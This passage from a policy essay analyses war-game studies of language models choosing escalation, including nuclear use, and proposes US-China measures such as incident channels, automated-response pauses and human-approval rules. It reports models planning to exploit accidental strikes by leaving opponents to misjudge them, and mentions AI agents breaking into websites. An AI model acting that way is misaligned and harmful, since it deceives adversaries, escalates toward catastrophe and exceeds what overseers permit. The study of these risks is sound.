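The scoring also rewarded escalation. The more forceful side gained territory, and a side that had lost outright got no further turn to retaliate. A game could end in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn. Nuclear deterrence depends on the expectation of retaliation, but no one could retaliate after a strike on the final turn of these games. If a model ignored the prospect of retaliation, its behavior may have reflected the rules of the game.

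The same rules make it harder to interpret how the models responded to threats. After nuclear threats or strikes, opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time, and no model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when losing badly. A human government in that position might well have bargained. But the game awarded territory for force, and a concession brought no peace agreement, sanctions relief or time to recover.

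The sample is also small, at twelve games. GPT-5.2 won six of the eight games with a deadline and none of the four without one. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would still occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. A larger tournament would be inexpensive and could settle whether deadlines matter.

Payne added accidents to the games. Whenever a model chose an action at or above nuclear signalling, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would raise it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. If the chance is 10 per cent for each action, ten actions carry a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident, and 86 per cent of the games had one. Accidents took GPT-5.2 to all-out nuclear war twice, after it had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Payne writes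 in some footnotes that it chose all-out war, but he is clear in the main text that only Gemini did so deliberately.

Accidents are a problem for deterrence because the victim sees an attack and has to guess the reason. The models could have publicly admitted the mistake, but some planned to exploit it, reasoning that the opponent would now think them more reckless than they were.

### Whether a simulated choice predicts a real one

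In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI tested eight models on 151 short scenarios written by international-relations specialists. About half the scenarios concerned escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied which country faced the decision and how the scenario framed it. They put every version to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

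Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and none of Claude's. Threats made up 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. In Payne's tournament, by contrast, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

Some of the gap comes from repetition. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 choices. If each carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the scoring, the opponent's behaviour, the deadlines or the choice of models. The choice of models cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 appeared in both studies. It almost never used nuclear weapons when asked a single question, but used them in 64 per cent of its games when it played for territory.

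Wording seems to have mattered less than the rules. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and raising a nuclear strike as an option, GPT-5.2's rate of choosing nuclear threats or use rose by about 4 percentage points. The largest increase for any model was about 8 points. Changing the country had a bigger effect. Nuclear answers averaged 31 per cent across the models for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This gap may reflect bias or real differences in how those countries would act, but the results don't show which.

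The models' answers also varied between runs. They were the same in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model but also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee restraint. Another study that Jensen and colleagues cite found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

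A government that wants to deter a rival has to guess how the rival will respond to a threat. If the rival's staff rely on software that recommends a nuclear threat on one run and negotiation on the next, the government could not know which recommendation they will see, even if it understood the software perfectly.

These results do not predict what a fielded system would do. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with particular instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the general version they tested. The results are more relevant to software that advises commanders, such as the Maven system that American forces used in Iran, than to the software that lets a drone return fire, which is not a language model making decisions about national survival. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use, but a model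 could still influence which options those people see.

A better test would run the actual advisory system, set up as it is in use, through the same scenario twice, changing only whether there is a deadline. To measure the effect of speed itself, a separate version would keep the deadline fixed and cut the time allowed for each decision from an hour to a minute. Officers would have to play the same versions, because a model that escalates under a deadline is more worrying if officers in the same position hold back. The rules should also let a losing side retaliate after defeat and gain something from a compromise.

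### What a threat needs when machines are fast

A threat works only if the threatened side can still choose to stop. On the ridge from the first section, when only A had automated its drones, A could destroy B's remaining five drones in less than 20 seconds, while B's crews needed 40 seconds to understand a shot and order a response. A radio message telling B to withdraw or lose the rest could have worked only if A then waited, because otherwise the drones would have been gone before B could obey. In a steered conflict, the faster side has to slow down for its threats to work.

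A also has to leave B something worth saving. If B's government expects A to keep attacking after B withdraws, it gains nothing by giving in, and if it has nuclear weapons, it may threaten to use them. A's control of the tempo helps if B believes A has it, because only a side that can halt its own forces can credibly promise to do so.

The United States and Iran reached a ceasefire in April 2026, shortly before President Trump's deadline. The timing doesn't prove that his threat produced the ceasefire, but Iran's leaders had time to choose and something to gain by stopping. A drone crew with 20 seconds to decide, or a model on the last turn of Payne's game, did not have both.

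In a runaway conflict, the commanders on both sides may want to comply with a threat but be unable to. Once both patrols on the ridge were automated, eleven missiles landed before either commander could order a halt. Nobody could have acted on a threat made during those 40 seconds. Threats also cannot deter a glint of light or a software fault from starting such a fight, because nobody chooses those events.

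Deterrence can still influence the decisions people make earlier. B could warn that it will treat armed drones within a kilometre of the line as hostile, and A's government would have days to keep them away. A is more likely to believe the warning if B backs it with automatic fire, but B can then no longer choose to hold fire when a storm blows a drone across the line. This is another reason to automate defence but leave retaliation to people.

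Threats can work again after a burst of automated fighting if both governments still have something to lose and have time to think. If each keeps its artillery under human orders, either can offer to hold fire if the other does too. Each would have to trust that the other's artillery also fires only on human orders.

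## Whether rivals can agree to slow a conflict down

Rivals could replace some of that trust with an agreement, made before a crisis, about what their machines may do. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Brookings senior fellow Melanie Sisson, offers ways to choose what such an agreement should cover first. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, released the paper in late 2025 with replies from an American and two Chinese specialists. Sisson and the three respondents take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

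### How each limit would work in a crisis

States could forbid their software to take certain actions on its own, such as striking a rival's missile-warning network. During an automated cyber exchange, each side's software would leave that network alone while retaliating elsewhere, so the rival's generals would keep the sensors they need to judge what is happening. This helps in a runaway conflict, but in a steered one, the side in control can still order the same strike by hand. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief in the first half of Joe Biden's presidency, proposes a broader agreement in which the United States and China would promise not to use AI at all to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications. That would help in both kinds of conflict, as long as leaders kept the promise.

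Either version needs software that can recognise a nuclear network. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua points out that missiles, bombers and satellite links often serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a program attacking an ordinary military link might cut a nuclear one. No government is likely to publish a list of its most important links.

Kahl also proposes that both countries promise to have a person authorise any use of weapons when their forces meet in peacetime, for example when a fighter intercepts a patrol aircraft. On the ridge, if human crews decided on both sides, a shot and its reply would land 43 seconds apart, so a commander could call a halt after the first missile instead of the eleventh. Requiring a human decision therefore helps in a runaway conflict, but in a steered one it removes the faster side's lead. Governments are therefore more likely to accept the rule for peacetime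 encounters than for war. The rule would need an exception for shooting down incoming missiles.

Two governments could instead agree on restrained response rules. If each automatic reply is at most 0.8 times as strong as the attack it answers, the exchange shrinks. The force of all the attacks together, including the first, can never exceed

1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 times the first act.

The rule also works if both systems overestimate every attack by 20 per cent, because each reply is still only 0.96 times as strong as the last attack and the exchange dies out. The two sides don't need to communicate during the crisis. The rule helps only in a runaway conflict, because in a steered one the faster side already chooses how hard to hit.

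An agreed pause would stop automatic attacks on both sides for a fixed time once the fighting crossed a set limit, such as two replies within five minutes. In the flash crash of 2010, one exchange's computer halted all its traders at once, but two states would each have to stop their own systems and trust the other to do the same. A pause gives commanders in a runaway conflict time to understand what has happened. In a steered conflict, it gives the slower side time to comply with a demand, though the faster side could allow that time without an agreement.

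A hotline lets officials explain an incident or ask for a halt. It helps in a steered conflict if the person who answers can reach someone able to stop the attack. In a runaway conflict it helps only after something else has stopped the machines.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested in 2021 that states negotiate an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. Their model was the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea, which required captains to keep clear of each other's ships, signal their intentions and avoid simulating attacks. The two navies also met every year to discuss violations. A version for drones could set minimum distances and forbid manoeuvres that software is likely to classify as an attack. It would help in both kinds of conflict, mainly by making the first shot less likely.

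### What to limit first

Sisson divides an AI-related military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis can begin with a technical failure, which may be an error engineers can identify, an error they can't, or a natural disturbance of a signal. It can also begin when a government's AI-enabled system disrupts or destroys something, on purpose or by accident. The affected country may respond with more AI-enabled systems, which creates new chances for failure.

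She does not rank these causes and responses herself. She sets out three ways to do it:

- by **risk**, which is the probability of a crisis multiplied by its seriousness;
- by **volume**, the number of foreseeable scenarios that lead to a crisis;
- by **time**, how soon the technology will be ready for military use.

Governments could combine any of these with the expected harm to civilians. The invented figures below show how much the choice matters.

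| | Risk (yearly probability × seriousness) | Foreseeable scenarios | Years until ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence strikes a rival's network | 10% × 20 = 2 | 40 | 0 |
| Automated drone patrols exchange fire | 20% × 5 = 1 | 60 | 1 |
| Warning software reports a false nuclear attack | 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 | 10 | 5 |

The false nuclear warning ranks first by risk, the drone patrols by volume and the cyber defence by time. The risk ranking is also fragile. If the yearly probability of a false nuclear warning were 0.05 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, its risk score would fall to 0.5 and it would rank last. Sisson acknowledges that there is no accepted way to estimate such probabilities and sees no basis for trusting one method over another.

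Sun agrees that the probabilities can't be calculated for now. He would start with technologies close to deployment and keep watching the less mature ones, in case one suddenly comes into use. He also wants different rules for different tasks. People should stay in or on the loop for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations, but could gradually let some surveillance and supply systems run on their own.

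In the other Chinese reply, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua is more doubtful that method alone can do much. She says the two countries are in a security dilemma, in which each one's efforts to protect itself make the other less secure, and she thinks rebuilding basic trust is the only way forward. She still considers a technical discussion of rankings a good place to start. That seems right, since two governments can compare lists of dangers without revealing any software, and the differences between the lists would show what each fears most.

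Nuclear command systems are the strongest candidate for an early agreement, because an attack on them could turn a small exchange into a nuclear crisis. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Sisson says U.S. and Chinese leaders should quickly be told of any incident affecting these systems. A ban on AI inside a country's own nuclear command system is less likely. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Sun calls a complete ban unrealistic. He proposes breaking nuclear operations into steps, identifying the risks of AI at each one and agreeing on red lines. Sun's approach is compatible with Kahl's pledge, which concerns attacks on the other country's system.

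### What governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not apply to drones, conventional missiles or cyberattacks.

In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to open a new government dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry says a first round took place in September as part of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). At a summit in Washington later that month, the two presidents agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and to hold the next exchange by November (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

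It is unconfirmed whether that exchange took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave the date as 27 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that leaders' meeting was separate from the dialogue.

Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the next day that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's state news agency quoted Xi as calling for AI to remain "under human control", a much vaguer commitment (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

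The incident channel also lacks public rules. As of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, says in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides need to settle which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one.

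Most public discussion of the channel concerns accidents with civilian AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. A military cyber defence that strikes a foreign network might also fit Triolo's description, but armed forces have more reason than companies to keep the incident secret.

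A wider group of states tried in November to regulate autonomous weapons at a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest (Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026)). The conference instead gave government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules, and decisions need the consent of all 128 parties, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports.

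Even a binding protocol might not slow an exchange between machines, because the debate in Geneva is mainly about protecting civilians and keeping people accountable. The International Committee of the Red Cross's proposal to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons comes closer to doing so. That ban could arguably cover a patrol whose behaviour depends on an enemy's secret software, even if the patrol behaves predictably in its owner's tests.

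### A phone call during a cyber exchange

Suppose A's automated cyber defence detects an intrusion, traces it to a server in B and disables the server. But the intruder was a criminal group using B's equipment. B's cyber defence retaliates, A's responds, and further replies follow every 30 seconds. A's officials want to call B and explain. The times below are invented. The first column assumes nobody has planned for such a call, and the second assumes trained staff, good records and an open line.

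| Step | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| A's staff notice that their software is attacking B | 15 minutes | 2 minutes |
| They establish what set it off | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| A's duty officer reaches B's and proves who is calling | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |
| B's officials check the story and order a halt | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| **Total** | **120 minutes** | **30 minutes** |
| **Automated replies in that time** | **240** | **60** |

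An hour to find the cause is optimistic, since OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face.

Even the prepared officials finish their call only after 60 replies. By then, an exchange that grows by 10 per cent with each reply has reached 304 times its starting level, as the earlier table shows, and one that shrinks by 10 per cent with each reply has nearly ended without a call. For the call to take effect before the second reply, all four steps would have to fit into less than a minute. Better telephones would save very little time, because officials spend most of it finding out what happened and deciding what to do.

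Now suppose both governments have agreed that after two replies their systems will stop attacking foreign networks for four hours, while continuing to block intrusions at home. The exchange stops after one minute. The unprepared officials still need two hours, but they finish two hours before the pause ends. The agreement should also require a named officer to switch automatic attacks back on. Otherwise the software would resume the exchange after four hours, even if the call had failed.

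If A pauses alone, as on the ridge, the pause works only if B's software attacks solely in reply. B might have written a harsher rule years earlier for an ordinary war, without considering that A might call.

B also has to believe the explanation. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who sees value in a hotline but says it is unclear how either country could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A country that attacked deliberately might call it an accident to delay the other's response.

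If a government halts its attacks, that is stronger evidence that the first strike was an accident than a call saying so. Suppose B thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If 90 per cent of governments that had an accident would call to explain, and 60 per cent of deliberate attackers would make the same call, a call raises the chance of an accident only to 60 per cent. If 90 per cent of governments that had an accident would halt their attacks, and only 10 per cent of deliberate attackers would, a halt raises the chance to 90 per cent. A halt therefore makes the call more believable and also gives officials time to make it.

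Someone could also use AI to convincingly imitate a general's voice and order a false halt or make a false threat. Kahl proposes that both governments agree on ways to verify text and voice messages and promise not to fake or manipulate them. A call also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary.

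### Whether the faster side would accept a pause

A pause takes away part of the faster side's advantage. If one army decides every ten minutes and its enemy every hour, a two-hour pause takes away the faster army's chance to act on twelve decisions and the slower army's chance to act on two. The slower army can also use the time to repair its radars and work out what is happening. A government sure that its army is faster would therefore have good reason to refuse a pause.

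Few governments can be that sure when they sign, because the crisis may come years later. Suppose accepting the pause will cost a government 20 if its rival proves slower, and refusing it will cost 100 if the rival proves just as fast. With *p* as the chance that the rival is as fast, the pause is worth accepting if

100*p* > 20(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above one sixth.

American and Chinese officials may disagree about *p*. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in making its own chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any cooperation. VOA also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, who says China's armed forces want AI to act faster than their adversaries. If each government expects to be faster, both may refuse a pause that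 would protect them.

A narrower pause is easier to accept. It could cover only peacetime incidents and automatic retaliation, without restricting defence or declared wars. The faster side would then not lose momentum in a campaign, because none would be under way. However, the pause would not apply in the middle of a war, when an automated exchange might reach nuclear command systems.

### How to check a limit on speed

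It is hard to tell from outside whether a drone is autonomous, and Kahl points out that the same cyber tools may run on civilian and military networks. Inspectors who looked closely enough to resolve either problem might learn secrets that would help an attacker.

Rivals can check some limits on speed without inspecting each other's code. If the patrols on the ridge stayed at least 12 kilometres apart, instead of 900 metres, a crew would have the 40 seconds it needs before a missile arrived, and radar could measure the distance every day. Kahl's suggestion that each side announce its drone swarm exercises is also easy to check, because the other side can watch for unannounced ones.

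Distance gives no such protection in cyberspace, where the exchange may be fastest, so governments would have to rely more on records. Each could give the other a digital fingerprint of its response rules, a short code calculated from the text that does not reveal it. If an incident led to a dispute, each government could show its rules to an agreed investigator, who would check that they matched the fingerprint. This would expose a government that rewrote its rules afterwards, but would not prove that its software had been running the original ones.

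An agreement can help even if it only makes cheating harder. In the earlier game, where both governments prefer mutual restraint, announced exercises and minimum distances might raise each government's confidence that the other will show restraint from 60 per cent to 70. That would be above the two-thirds each needs to keep people in the decision. These measures would not help in a prisoner's dilemma.

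### What "human control" would have to mean

The automated clash on the ridge could comply with the Shenzhen understanding as Bessent described it. People were involved, since a commander on each side sent the patrol out and switched on its software, and twelve drones are hardly a "major military operation". The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, raises the same difficulty by asking whether a person must approve each attack or only the operation as a whole.

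A definition that requires approval of each attack may still achieve little. Sun writes that in many systems people only give formal approval and have no real opportunity to intervene, and he wants governments to be able to show that human control is genuine.

The United States and China could agree on a narrow rule without agreeing on the whole concept. One version would require a named officer to approve any automated attack on the other country's territory or networks in peacetime. The officer would have to wait at least ten minutes and have evidence from a second source before approving it. Officers could practise the rule, and each part of it would leave a record. It would not settle what human control should mean in a major war, but it would have stopped A's cyber defence from disabling B's server based on one bad trace.

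### What would count as success

A drill in which duty officers call each other at unannounced times would be a better early sign of progress than more meetings or longer joint statements. If the officers regularly finish all four steps in 30 minutes, governments will know how long a pause must last. The drill would also reveal, before a crisis, if nobody answers at three in the morning.

The two countries could then connect copies of their cyber defences to a closed test network, feed one a false alarm and see whether both stop after the agreed number of replies. The test would show each country something about how the other's software behaves, so they might begin with simplified versions.

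The strongest evidence would come from a real incident in which the machines stopped after one or two replies, officials talked during the pause, and both governments kept automatic attacks switched off until they understood the cause. One such case would not show that the agreement would survive a war, and the public might never hear of it. An incident in which the systems paused but nobody used the line would be half a success, because the pause would have given the two governments four hours to talk.
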